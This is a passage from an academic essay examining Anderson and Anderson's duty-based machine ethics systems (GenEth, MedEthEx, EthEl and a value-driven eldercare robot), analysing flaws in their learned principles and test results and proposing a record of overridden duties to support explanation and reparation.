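Anderson and Anderson match the swerve to clause 4 and speeding to clause 5, but these matches are reversed. The swerve has a speed-limit differential of 0, so it fails clause 4, and speeding has an autonomy differential of −2, so it fails clause 5. The slip doesn't affect the principle, but it would matter in use because the Andersons want a machine to justify an action by citing the clause that selected it and the cases behind that clause.

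The table also shows that the six cases don't need clause 2, since clause 3 covers the hay bale case too. People were at risk in that case, so no training case establishes that damage to a car alone is a good enough reason to take over from the driver.

### Ties

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle learned from so few cases won't cover everything an assisted-driving system might face. Some of the situations it doesn't cover are close to the training cases.

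Suppose the driver starts to swerve around an object, as in the first case, but the automated control would hold the lane and hit it. Nobody would be hurt either way. Taking control scores (−1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Each action is then preferable to the other: taking control is 2 better on staying in lane, which satisfies clause 1, and leaving the driver alone is 2 better on avoiding collisions, which satisfies clause 2. The Andersons' scheme would rank the two actions as equal, although almost anyone would let the driver swerve.

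In a simpler case, a driver who is alone in the car is about to scrape a post, and the automated control could prevent it. Taking control gives differentials of (2, 0, −2, 0, 0), which satisfy clause 2. Leaving the driver alone gives (−2, 0, 2, 0, 0), which satisfy clause 5, because clause 5 has no minimum for collisions. The result is again a tie, even though collisions should be avoided according to the Andersons' summary of the principle.

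More cases would fix both faults. If an ethicist entered the post case with the verdict that the control should take over, its negative example would force clause 5 to require at least −1 on collisions. Entering the swerve case would do the same for clause 1. Someone has to think of these cases first, though GenEth can suggest what kind to try next, such as one involving a combination of duties that the principle doesn't yet include.

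The principle can also fail to put three actions in order. Anderson and Anderson describe the preference relation as transitive, which would allow a machine to sort any list of actions. But transitivity fails for three actions that differ only on lane, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. The action with −1 is preferable to the one with 0, because clause 5 tolerates a deficit of 1, and the action with 0 is preferable to the one with 1 for the same reason. Yet the action with −1 is not preferable to the one with 1, because the deficit is 2. This problem could affect a robot choosing among three or more actions, though it can't appear in a dilemma with only two.

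In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson suggests that if competing duties are very closely tied, "simply choosing either when time is up" would be enough. That is sensible when the duties really are balanced, but it is a poor way to handle the swerve and the post, where the tie comes from a missing case. The arbitrary choice would also determine which duty the agent overrides, and so whom, if anyone, it has to answer to afterwards.

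In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan gives a grimmer example. A car controlled by GenEth is about to be hit from behind, which will cause a pile-up that may kill six people. It could prevent the pile-up by steering into the car alongside, which belongs to family friends, but this would kill three children. Arvan expects that GenEth would almost certainly steer. The published principle doesn't support this, because not steering keeps the car in its lane and so satisfies clause 1. If an ethicist scored steering as better on imminent harm, steering would satisfy clause 3 and the result would be another tie, which is still alarming.

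### The Ethical Turing Test

To test GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson devised what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Ethicists and the system face the same dilemmas, and the system passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, reconsidering a patient's refusal of treatment (MedEthEx's dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took the test and agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%.

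This figure looks better than it is for two reasons. First, about 60% of the questions were training cases, including all six of the driving cases above. A match on those shows that other ethicists share the verdicts that went into the system, but only the remaining 11 or so questions test whether the principles extend to new cases. Second, one of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the system every time. The other four disagreed with it three, three, four and seven times. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. Each dilemma offers two actions, so guessing would match about half the time.

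Anderson and Anderson put more weight on the fact that all five ethicists agreed with the system in 17 dilemmas and a majority did in the other 11, which they take as evidence of a consensus. Some of those majorities were narrow. The 11 dilemmas had 17 disagreements between them, with at most two in each, so two ethicists must have disagreed in six of the dilemmas and one in the other five (6 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 17). The project's ethicist never disagreed, so the four outside ethicists must have split two against two in those six, which means that the majority depended on a member of the project in more than a fifth of all the dilemmas.

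Refusal of treatment was the most contested domain. The Andersons had chosen this dilemma because they thought ethicists agreed about it. In 2014 they attributed the disagreement to the domain's ethical sensitivity, and noted that people are also least likely to use an autonomous system there. They expected that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would raise agreement overall. It might, but the ethicists would then have help identifying those features, which is part of their work.

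Arvan objects that the test counts matches and ignores how bad the mismatches are. A machine that agreed with ethicists 99% of the time would still be unacceptable if the other 1% were atrocities. This seems right, and a better test would have ethicists rate how serious each mistake was. Arvan also thinks that the high agreement reflects easy questions. The Andersons could accept this, since they want machines to act only in cases that ethicists find easy enough to agree on, but then the 88% agreement is little evidence about harder ones.

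Arvan also objects to the duties themselves. Drivers sometimes leave their lane on an empty road to check whether something is wrong with the car, which is not unethical. This gets the same published scores as drifting, so the control would take over. An ethicist could fix this error by adding a feature, as with the patient who didn't respond. But Arvan points out that many Kantians would reject a duty to maximise the prevention of harm, and adding more cases would not settle that disagreement.

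### Hooker and Kim's objections

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, accept that machines should follow principles but object to where the Andersons get them. They first object that the method depends on ethicists' intuitions. An intuition isn't an argument, and experiments have found that morally irrelevant cues can sway people's intuitions. Hooker and Kim doubt that professional ethicists do better, though they admit that the review they cite is only indirect evidence, since it covers whether ethicists live by their beliefs, not how they judge cases. They also think the method conflicts with a common reason for building autonomous machines, avoiding human error.

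The Andersons have a partial answer in the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which they drew on in developing their approach. The method generalises from intuitions about particular cases and then tests the generalisations on further cases. GenEth's search for contradictions is a modest version of this, since it requires an ethicist to explain why two similar cases deserve different verdicts. It would catch an ethicist who was swayed by an irrelevant cue in one case but not in another, though not one who was consistently wrong. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson adds that ethics has experts like any other academic discipline, and that people overlook this because everyone makes ethical decisions daily.

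The second objection concerns autonomy. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that falsely testifies against a manager, sending her to prison, to raise its share price. They argue that if 10,000 stockholders each gain one unit of benefit, the Andersons' system has to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to rule out the false testimony. With one stockholder, −2 would be enough. But the wrong done to the manager surely doesn't depend on how many people profit from it.

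This would be a strong objection to a system that added up scores, but GenEth's clauses set minimums instead, and a minimum on autonomy can block an action however large the benefit. In the principle for medication reminders, a benefit differential of 3 is enough on its own. Suppose an ethicist enters the case of the manager, scoring autonomy at −2 for framing her and +2 for leaving her alone. To exclude the negative example, GenEth would have to add a minimum of −3 on autonomy to the benefit clause. Framing her has an autonomy differential of −4, so it would then fail that clause. The ethicist would still have to supply the verdict, and Hooker and Kim are right that the system contains no account of what autonomy is.

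They offer one of their own. People act for reasons, so every action follows a plan of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". An agent violates someone's autonomy by interfering with that person's plan. If you plan to cross the road when no cars are coming, pulling you back from an empty road interferes with your plan, but pulling you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed does not. Your plan never included crossing in front of a car. Plans must also pass a test of generality, which requires that the agent be able to believe the reasons for the plan would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted on them. Stealing a watch because nobody is guarding it fails this test, since the shop would lock its watches away if everyone did the same.

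Hooker and Kim then return to the patient who refuses a medication of small benefit. The Andersons' ethicist judged that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, because a report interferes with nothing the patient plans to do. If notification led to a loss of privileges, it could interfere with the patient's plans, but it would still be acceptable if the patient had given informed consent to that arrangement. They assume that notifying does more good, so their principles favour it, which is the opposite of the verdict that GenEth learned from.

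Hooker and Kim's account makes explicit what GenEth leaves inside a score of −1, so a designer could argue with it. But it doesn't protect the autonomy of a patient who simply doesn't want to be reported on, because that patient has a preference but no plan. Many people would see that as a reason to look for a better account. Hooker and Kim also rely on intuition more than they suggest. The example of the manager works only because readers already think it wrong to frame her.

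### Acting only where ethicists agree

Intuitions help least where ethicists disagree, and Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions in such cases. They require a consensus of ethicists for every verdict that GenEth learns from. They argue that consensus is likely in the areas where people will use autonomous machines, partly because we agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree, GenEth can show whether they see different features, score the same features differently or weigh them differently.

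Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have no way to abstain, because not choosing is itself a choice. In the driving example, for instance, the control will either take over or leave the driver in charge, even if ethicists can't agree on which it should do. MedEthEx could hand a hard case back to its user because it only gave advice. Hooker and Kim also point out that the Andersons hope machine ethics will help to resolve dilemmas that have defeated human ethicists, which is difficult if machines must avoid those dilemmas.

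The requirement is also stricter than it looks. It would bar a machine from acting on six of the 28 dilemmas in the Andersons' own test if an even split among the outside ethicists counts as genuine disagreement. A designer could enforce the rule by keeping machines out of whole domains, but the ethicists in the test disagreed over individual cases within a domain. A machine already in use may fail to detect which cases are disputed.

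The Andersons have since relaxed their position on driving. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson says that until recently they opposed letting machines act autonomously where lives are at stake, because even ethicists disagree about how to weigh the considerations. She now makes an exception for driverless cars because, she says, they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers and everyone agrees that causing the least harm matters. To win public acceptance, she would let the public help decide what the cars should do when someone may die, and adopt the majority's view, probably society by society. She considers this consistent with leaving life-and-death decisions to humans, since people would set the rules in advance and answer for the results. But her proposal replaces a consensus of ethicists with a majority vote in the cases where mistakes are most serious, and a majority can outvote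 the people a decision will harm.

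## Running the principle in a robot that acts over time

MedEthEx and GenEth each settle one choice between two actions. A robot that looks after people has to choose among several actions throughout the day, and what it does now affects the choices it faces later. The Andersons handle this by applying the principle repeatedly. The robot scores every action open to it, uses the principle to rank them, performs the highest-ranked one, and then starts again with new scores.

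The Andersons worked this out for EthEl (Ethical Eldercare Robot), which would remind the residents of an assisted living facility to take their medication, fetch things for them and call a nurse when they need one. The complete EthEl exists only in a scenario they wrote, but they have built simpler robots like it. By 2010 they had one that reminds patients to take medication, and by 2017 they had the value-driven agent, which chooses among six actions.

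### When to notify an overseer

*Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010) describes the Andersons' medication robot. They programmed Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to find a patient, bring the medication, talk to the patient and, if necessary, e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor. The robot has to balance the benefit of the medication, the harm of going without it and respect for the patient's autonomy. It could violate that autonomy by reminding the patient too often or notifying the overseer too soon. As far as the Andersons knew, it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

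The overseer gives the robot five pieces of information:

- when the patient should take the medication
- the greatest harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable, for example)
- how many hours it would take for that harm to occur
- the greatest good the medication could do
- how many hours it would take for that benefit to be lost.

The robot uses these to work out how the duty scores change over time. As the hours pass without a dose, reminding the patient scores higher on preventing harm and providing benefit, and not reminding scores lower. Once the patient has disregarded a reminder, the scores for notifying and not notifying change in the same way. The robot acts when acting becomes preferable under the principle.

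Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the rule that GenEth learned for notifying. Harm and autonomy have scores from −1 to +1, and benefit has scores from −2 to +2. Notifying is preferable to not notifying if the differentials meet at least one of these conditions:

- at least 1 on minimising harm
- at least 3 on maximising benefit
- at least −1 on minimising harm, −3 on maximising benefit and −1 on respecting autonomy.

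Suppose a patient is due to take a painkiller at 10 a.m. but ignores the reminder. The doctor has told the robot that the patient will suffer some harm (scored 1) after four hours and lose a large benefit (scored 2) over six hours. If the scores change in whole steps, the benefit at stake reaches 1 at 1 p.m. and the harm reaches 1 at 2 p.m. In the table, each set of numbers lists harm, benefit and autonomy in that order.

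| Time | Notify | Do not notify | Differentials | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, +1) | (0, 0, −2) | Do not notify |
| 1 p.m. | (0, +1, −1) | (0, −1, +1) | (0, +2, −2) | Do not notify |
| 2 p.m. | (+1, +1, −1) | (−1, −1, +1) | (+2, +2, −2) | Notify |

At 1 p.m. the differentials meet none of the conditions. Reversing the subtraction gives (0, −2, +2), which meets the third, so the robot should wait. At 2 p.m. the harm differential is 2, which is enough to justify notifying. If missing the painkiller did no harm and only made the patient less comfortable, the robot would wait until 4 p.m., when the benefit differential reaches 4.

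MedEthEx always advised accepting a fully autonomous refusal, but the robot's rule makes no exception for one. The autonomy score goes no higher than +1, and the condition on harm ignores autonomy. The robot would therefore report a competent patient who refused a drug on religious grounds as soon as harm was at stake. This is easier to defend than it sounds, because telling a nurse forces nothing on the patient, and the nurse can judge how well considered the refusal is. But the robot will still override autonomy in cases where MedEthEx would have respected it.

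### The value-driven agent

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running the value-driven agent in both a simulated robot and a real one. The agent has six possible actions: charge its battery, remind a patient to take medication, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn a patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and look for a task.

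*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how the robot chooses its actions. The robot first reduces its sensor readings and stored instructions to ten yes-or-no perceptions. Two record whether its battery is low and whether it is fully charged, and one records whether a reminder is due. Three record whether the robot has already reminded, engaged or warned the patient. The other four record whether the patient has refused medication, ignored a warning, failed to interact or stayed still for too long.

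A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, then converts the perceptions into a table called an action matrix, which scores every action on each of seven duties. The program learned this tree from examples supplied by the project's ethicist. The robot ranks the actions by comparing them in pairs under a principle with ten clauses, and does the highest-ranked one. It can repeat this about ten times a second, so a new perception quickly changes what it does.

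Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, add that if several actions tie for first, the robot may do any of them. It carries out the chosen action through smaller steps, such as walking across the room, that they do not consider ethically significant in themselves.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides from 2017, show the following action matrix.

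| Duty | Remind | Charge | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maximise good to patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Minimise harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

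The robot reminds the patient. Reminding is the only action that honours a commitment, presumably because a dose is due. Under clause 8 of the principle that Liao and colleagues print, an action is preferable to another if it is at least 1 better on honouring commitments, no worse on harm or immobility, at most 3 worse on readiness and at most 2 worse on good to the patient. Reminding is 2 better on commitments than every other action and stays within the other limits each time, so clause 8 makes it preferable to each of them. None of the other actions is preferable to reminding, because every clause requires an action to be at most 1 worse on commitments.

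Reminding overrides two duties, since it has a negative score on each and another action does better in the same row. It scores −1 on maintaining readiness, where charging scores +1, and −1 on good to the patient, where seeking a task scores +1. The ethicist seems to have counted the value of a medication reminder under commitments instead of under good to the patient, where the −1 may stand for other help that the robot can't give in the meantime.

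### The refused medication

In Anderson and Anderson's scenario for EthEl, the robot starts the day by charging, then goes round the residents offering to help. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, it interrupts its rounds to find one, then resumes them. It then has to deal with a resident who won't take his medication.

1. EthEl reminds the resident to take a drug that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says that he will take it later.
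2. EthEl accepts the postponement, because respect for his autonomy outweighs the small benefit at stake. It adjusts the scores for the reminder and goes back to its rounds, where it fetches a book for someone who can't reach it.
3. EthEl reminds him again. By now more is at stake, because a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug. He is still busy and ignores the robot.
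4. EthEl works out that accepting another postponement would violate its duty to prevent harm, and explains this to him. He still doesn't agree to take the drug.
5. EthEl finds a nurse and tells her that he has not agreed to take his medication. Its battery is running low, so it then returns to its charger.

The robot overrides beneficence when it accepts the postponement and respect for autonomy when it tells the nurse. The notifying rule gives the same verdicts if we score the first refusal like the 1 p.m. case above and the second like the 2 p.m. case.

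The value-driven agent handles a refusal slightly differently, because it can warn the patient before it notifies anyone. Liao and colleagues give its scores for a moment when the robot is fully charged and the patient has refused after a reminder. Five of the seven duties affect the choice.

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Maximise good to patient | Respect autonomy |
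|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The table lists the actions from best to worst according to the principle. Warning and notifying do equally well on harm, but warning intrudes less on the patient's autonomy, so it comes first. The robot notifies the overseer only if the patient does not respond well to the warning. Warning overrides the duties of good to the patient and respect for autonomy, because seeking a task would have served both better. GenEth's driving principle could leave actions tied or fail to put three of them in order, but neither happens here, because all 15 pairs of actions agree with this ranking.

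The ranking can be wrong if the robot's perceptions are wrong. Liao and colleagues also consider a robot whose sensors report that its battery is both low and full, and they add rules to settle such conflicts. A low reading rules out a full battery, but a full reading rules out a low one only if the battery is working normally. In their example the battery isn't working normally, so the robot concludes that it is low, and charging scores +2 on readiness instead of +1.

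Warning the patient still ranks first, but charging and seeking a task now tie for third. Charging is better by 3 on readiness, which satisfies clause 9, and seeking a task is better by 2 on good to the patient, which satisfies clause 4. If nothing were more urgent, a robot with these scores could seek a task when its battery was low.

### Unfinished tasks and residual obligations

EthEl keeps returning to duties it overrode earlier. It resumes its rounds after finding the nurse, reminds the resident again after letting him put off his medication, and ends up back at its charger. It is simpler to explain this by the unfinished rounds, the untaken medication and the low battery than by an attempt to make up for overriding those duties.

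Two value-driven agents might both have low batteries, one because it reminded a patient when it could have been charging, and the other because it stood in a corridor with nothing to do. If their perceptions are now the same, they will have the same scores and rank their actions in the same way, even though only one of them overrode a duty. Some of the perceptions record the past, such as whether the robot has warned the patient, but none records that it has overridden a duty.

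Ross thought an overridden duty leaves the agent with a reason it can still act on later, and these robots preserve that part of his view. The benefit of the medication still counts after EthEl accepts the postponement, and it counts for more as the hours pass. But Ross also required the agent to make it up to the person let down, which is an additional act, separate from carrying out the original duty late.

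To separate a residual obligation from an unfinished task, suppose that the resident takes his pill just before the nurse arrives and that EthEl's battery is full. No task remains, but EthEl has overridden his autonomy by involving the nurse, and he might reasonably expect it to tell him so and explain why. If EthEl owes him that, it has a residual obligation that arises from the override and not from any remaining need for the drug. Nothing in EthEl's scores would lead it to act on such an obligation.

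The published rule does not produce the fourth step of the scenario, in which EthEl explains itself to the resident before going to the nurse, so this step is not a counterexample. The rule only compares notifying with not notifying, and Anderson and Anderson do not list explaining among EthEl's ethically significant actions. The explanation could be one of the smaller steps through which the robot carries out a choice, in which case a programmer could delete it without changing any of the principle's verdicts. It also comes while the resident can still take the drug, so it works partly as a last attempt to persuade him.

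The Andersons evidently want robots to explain themselves to people who lose out. Their Scientific American article opens with two residents who want the television remote for different programmes. The robot gives it to one and tells the other that this is fair because he or she watched a favourite show the day before. The Andersons call this scenario theoretical, and the Nao robot could choose only among a few actions related to medication.

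The value-driven agent comes closer, since its principle selects the warning. But it does so because warning the patient violates autonomy less than notifying the overseer would, which reduces the damage in advance without addressing any that still occurs. The principle can only rank actions the robot has, and once the robot has notified the overseer, it has no action for telling the patient what it has done or apologising for it.

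## What these systems record about an overridden duty

To explain to a resident why it notified the nurse against his wishes, a robot needs information showing that it overrode his autonomy. It has this information when it selects an action, because it scores both notifying and not notifying the nurse on respect for autonomy. The Andersons did not examine what happens to the overridden duty's score afterward, but we can work it out from their published numbers.

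### From scores to a verdict

MedEthEx and GenEth both decide between two actions by subtracting one action's scores from the other's and checking the differences against the clauses of the principle.

GenEth doesn't keep the original duty scores, since Anderson and Anderson define a case as a list of differentials, the differences between two actions' scores. The next step also loses the size of the differentials. A clause is either true or false, so a differential of 4 passes a minimum of 1 just as a differential of 1 does. The final output is an action, without the duties that were weighed.

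The table follows the violated duties in four training cases. In each case the chosen action is the one the ethicists judged right.

| Case | Chosen action | Violated duty | Its score | Other action's score | Differential | Overridden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx 1: antibiotic | Accept | Non-maleficence | −2 | +2 | −4 | Yes |
| | | Beneficence | −2 | +2 | −4 | Yes |
| MedEthEx 3: chemotherapy | Try Again | Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 | Yes |
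| GenEth 1: swerve | Leave to driver | Staying in lane | −1 | −1 | 0 | No |
| GenEth 4: hay bale | Take control | Preventing collisions | −1 | −2 | +1 | No |
| | | Driver's autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 | Yes |

In the MedEthEx cases, the negative differentials correctly pick out the overridden duties. In the swerve case, the car leaves its lane whichever action the system chooses, so the differential for staying in the lane is 0 and doesn't record the violation. The differential is also 0 for preventing collisions, which both actions do, and for obeying the speed limit, which isn't at issue, so a 0 doesn't show whether a duty was violated, fulfilled or irrelevant.

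The differential is more misleading in the hay bale case. Taking control still scores −1 on preventing collisions, presumably because the car hits the bale, but the differential is +1 because braking would have been worse. Someone who saw only the differential would think the system had done well on that duty.

Neither of these hidden violations involves an overridden duty, because no available action would have served the duty better. They could still matter if harming someone is enough to create an obligation to make amends. In that case, the bale's owner may have a claim even though every option involved a collision.

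Differentials can also suggest an override where there was none. When the value-driven agent warns a patient who has refused medication, the warning scores 0 on maintaining readiness and −1 on respecting autonomy, while charging would score +1 and 0 respectively. Both differentials are −1, but warning violates only autonomy. On a scale from −2 to +2, only a differential of −3 or −4 guarantees that the chosen action violated the duty.

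MedEthEx avoids these problems because its two actions always have opposite scores on non-maleficence and beneficence, so halving the differential recovers the original score. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, so the other action's score can be worked out from the differential. The driving cases lack this symmetry, and Anderson and Anderson expected future versions of GenEth to handle more dilemmas that lack it. An agent that has to know what it owes should therefore keep each action's scores as well as the differentials.

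### Choosing among more than two actions

The value-driven agent has six actions to choose from, so it also has to compare the chosen action with the right alternatives. In the refused-medication case, the chosen action is warning and the runner-up is notifying the overseer, which does no better than warning on any duty. Comparing only these two would therefore not reveal any duty that warning overrides.

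Warning overrides two duties, and only comparing it with seeking a task reveals both. To find every override, the agent has to compare the chosen action's score on each duty with the best score any available action gets on that duty.

The agent has all the necessary numbers in its action matrix, but it doesn't seem to keep them. In the decision process that Liao and colleagues describe, the agent senses the situation, scores the actions and sorts them. The process has no step for saving the old matrix before the agent computes a new one.

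### What the explanations leave out

The Andersons propose justifying a decision by citing the clause that determined it. This justification shows why one duty prevailed, but often omits the duty it overrode.

The antibiotic case falls under MedEthEx's first clause, which Anderson and colleagues note depends only on autonomy. A justification based on this clause would be that accepting the refusal scores at least 3 points higher on respect for autonomy. It would leave out the patient's probable death, which his family would be most likely to ask about.

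Anderson and Anderson give a justification of this kind for the patient who doesn't respond to a reminder. Notifying the overseer scores 2 points better than not notifying on both benefit and interaction, and 2 points worse on autonomy. They justify notifying by citing the clause on interaction, and don't mention autonomy, the only duty on which notifying leaves the patient worse off.

Other clauses mention the losing duty only as a limit. MedEthEx's third clause, which covers the chemotherapy case, requires at least 1 on non-maleficence and at least −2 on autonomy. A patient told this would learn that the intrusion on his autonomy was within the permitted range, but not how large it was.

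Citing the training cases behind a clause can add detail, but only about other patients. Suppose a patient makes a fully autonomous decision to refuse a treatment that would prevent moderate harm and bring no other benefit. Accepting the refusal gives differentials of (−2, 0, +3), which satisfy only the first clause. The case behind that clause is the antibiotic refusal, with differentials of (−4, −4, +3). This precedent supports the decision well because much more was at stake there, but for the same reason it overstates what this patient stands to lose.

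Liao and colleagues observe that the existing value-driven agent can't explain its actions, because much of its knowledge is only implicit in its decision tree and its principle. They therefore represent the choice as a set of arguments. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour, which assumes that the action's full list of scores is acceptable. If a clause of the principle makes one action preferable to another, the preferred action gets a further argument that attacks this assumption about the other action. The agent should take an action whose supporting argument survives these attacks.

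When the patient has refused medication, four actions each have an argument in their favor: warning, notifying, charging and seeking a task. Reminding and engaging have none because they satisfy no duty. Of the four arguments, only the one for warning is not attacked.

According to the resulting explanation, warning satisfies the duty to minimise harm by 1, and this overrides violations of 1 each of two other duties, good to the patient and respect for autonomy. Citing only the clause that ranks warning above charging would have left out autonomy, because that clause sets no effective limit on it.

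An explanation of why the agent didn't charge its battery omits part of this information. Warning and charging both score −1 on good to the patient, so Liao and colleagues conclude that this duty "has no role in this explanation". That is a reasonable answer to the question, but a robot that used the answer to work out what it owed would overlook that it had overridden this duty, since seeking a task would have scored +1.

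### No duty of reparation

Even a robot with a complete explanation would have no reason to act on it unless one of its duties required it to, most obviously a duty of reparation. The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, lists their work from 2004 onwards, including four programs that evaluate actions: Jeremy, MedEthEx, GenEth and the value-driven agent.

None of the published duties for these programs is a duty of reparation. Jeremy's duties cover only pleasure, and MedEthEx's cover only harm, benefit and autonomy. GenEth's medication domain adds interaction to these, and its driving domain has the five duties about lanes, collisions, autonomy, speed and imminent harm. The value-driven agent has a duty to honour commitments, which resembles Ross's fidelity, but no duty that applies after it has failed to honour one. The search and rescue duties remain unchecked, because Anderson and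 Anderson tested a principle for that domain in 2014 without listing its duties.

An ethicist could add reparation to GenEth by entering a case in which the right action is to apologise. But apologising is right only if the agent has let someone down. Two situations could be identical now, even though in one of them the robot went to the nurse against the patient's wishes an hour ago. GenEth would treat different verdicts on the two as a contradiction until the ethicist added a feature for the earlier override. A robot using the resulting principle would need a record of its past overrides to score that feature.

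The Andersons' definition of a prima facie duty gives a designer little reason to record an overridden duty. They call a prima facie duty "binding unless it is overridden" by at least one other duty. Read literally, this means an overridden duty no longer binds the agent, so the agent has nothing to make up for. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they give the example of a promise that would cause great harm if kept. They explain that the duty not to cause harm may override the promise, then turn to the advantages of Ross's approach. Ross himself went on to say that the agent must make it up to the promisee.

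On a milder reading, "binding" only means "what the agent ought to do in the end". Ross would then agree that an overridden duty isn't binding, and the definition leaves open what remains of it. This reading fits the Andersons' own scenario better, since the benefit of the drug still counts after EthEl accepts the postponement. If the duty had lapsed when autonomy overrode it, EthEl would have had no reason to return until the doctor's warning about pain gave it a new one.

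### An override record

The missing information would be easy to store. For each duty that its action overrides, an agent could save:

- the duty and the chosen action's score on it
- the best score that any other available action had on that duty, and which action that was
- the person to whom the agent owed the duty.

We can call this an override record. The shortfall is the best available score minus the chosen action's score, and it measures how far the action overrode the duty. These are the records for four of the choices above.

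| Choice | Overridden duty | Score | Best alternative | Shortfall | Owed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept refusal of antibiotic | Non-maleficence | −2 | Try Again (+2) | 4 | Patient |
| | Beneficence | −2 | Try Again (+2) | 4 | Patient |
| Try again to persuade cancer patient | Autonomy | −1 | Accept (+1) | 2 | Patient |
| Take control near hay bale | Autonomy | −1 | Leave to driver (+1) | 2 | Driver |
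| Warn patient who refused medication | Good to patient | −1 | Seek task (+1) | 2 | Patient |
| | Autonomy | −1 | Seek task, charge, engage or remind (0) | 1 | Patient |

The override record has no entry for the swerve, because leaving the driver in control overrides no duty. The agent should also keep the full table of scores, since the override record omits violations it couldn't avoid, such as hitting the hay bale. For the value-driven agent, that means 42 small numbers per decision. But it decides about ten times a second, so a half-minute warning could produce 300 copies of the same override entry. The agent would have to treat these as one override, or it might apologise for each copy.

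The last column can't be filled in from the scores, because they don't identify the people affected. It is easy to complete here only because each of these duties concerns one obvious person. When EthEl interrupts its rounds to fetch a nurse, it overrides beneficence towards all the residents it hasn't yet visited, and the score doesn't show who they are. Anderson and colleagues combine a duty's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single score, so a −2 could in principle reflect effects on one person or several. In Jeremy, the user names each person affected, and a designer could require the same for every duty.

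The scores are also forecasts. Anderson and Anderson use time and probability to help set a score but leave them out of the principle, so a −1 does not show whether the harm was certain or only likely. An agent that meant to repair harm would have to check what actually happened.

The record also doesn't show what would make up for the violation, or whether anything needs to. The largest shortfalls in the table are for the patient who refused the antibiotic on religious grounds, but the clinician respected his wishes, and an apology for that would probably confuse him. The cancer patient has a shortfall of only 2, but he might reasonably expect the clinician to explain why she raised the subject again after he had said no.

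## Deciding whether an overridden duty leaves the agent with obligations

Duty scores alone can't settle whether the clinician owes the cancer patient an explanation, which is a moral question. A designer could hold that the agent owes something because it overrode a duty, or that it has only the obligations it would have anyway out of ordinary decency. A utilitarian designer would have it explain or make amends only when that does enough good. Other designers might say that a machine can't owe anything, so its makers or users have to make amends. Still others might say it should act as if it owed something, whatever its moral status.

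Most philosophical work on this question concerns genuine moral dilemmas, in which an agent ought to do each of two things but can't do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Ross's broken appointment isn't such a dilemma, because helping the accident victims clearly comes first. But the debate about dilemmas also covers what remains after the agent has acted, and those arguments apply to overridden duties too.

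### The agent owes something

Bernard Williams argued in his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency* that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Someone who believes that a train leaves at six, and also that it leaves at seven, will drop one belief on seeing the timetable. But someone who wants both to stay at a party and to get some sleep will still want the sleep after deciding to stay. Williams thought that an "ought" we don't act on can survive our decision in the same way. People who break a promise for good reasons may regret breaking it even if they are certain they chose rightly, and their regret may lead them to try to make it up to the person they let down. GenEth treats a moral conflict more like a conflict of beliefs, since nothing remains of the losing duty once the principle has selected an action.

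The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus defended a stronger view. On her view, as Greenspan (1983) summarises it, a doctor with two patients in equal need ought to save each of them, even though he can't save both. Marcus argued that moral rules that lead to such a conflict are still consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone could obey them all. She thought that the doctor would rightly feel guilty whichever patient he saved, and that we should arrange our lives so that these conflicts arise less often. A care robot could follow this advice by asking new residents whether it may call a nurse if they refuse their medication.

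Neither argument shows that the agent has to do anything for the person let down. Joel Feinberg's 1978 example of a hiker comes closer. A blizzard catches the hiker in the mountains, so he breaks into a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. He was justified, but almost everyone would agree that he owes the owner compensation. Feinberg explains this by saying that the owner's property rights remained in force even though the hiker was right to infringe them. The example is persuasive because the hiker owes a particular person a debt whose size we roughly know.

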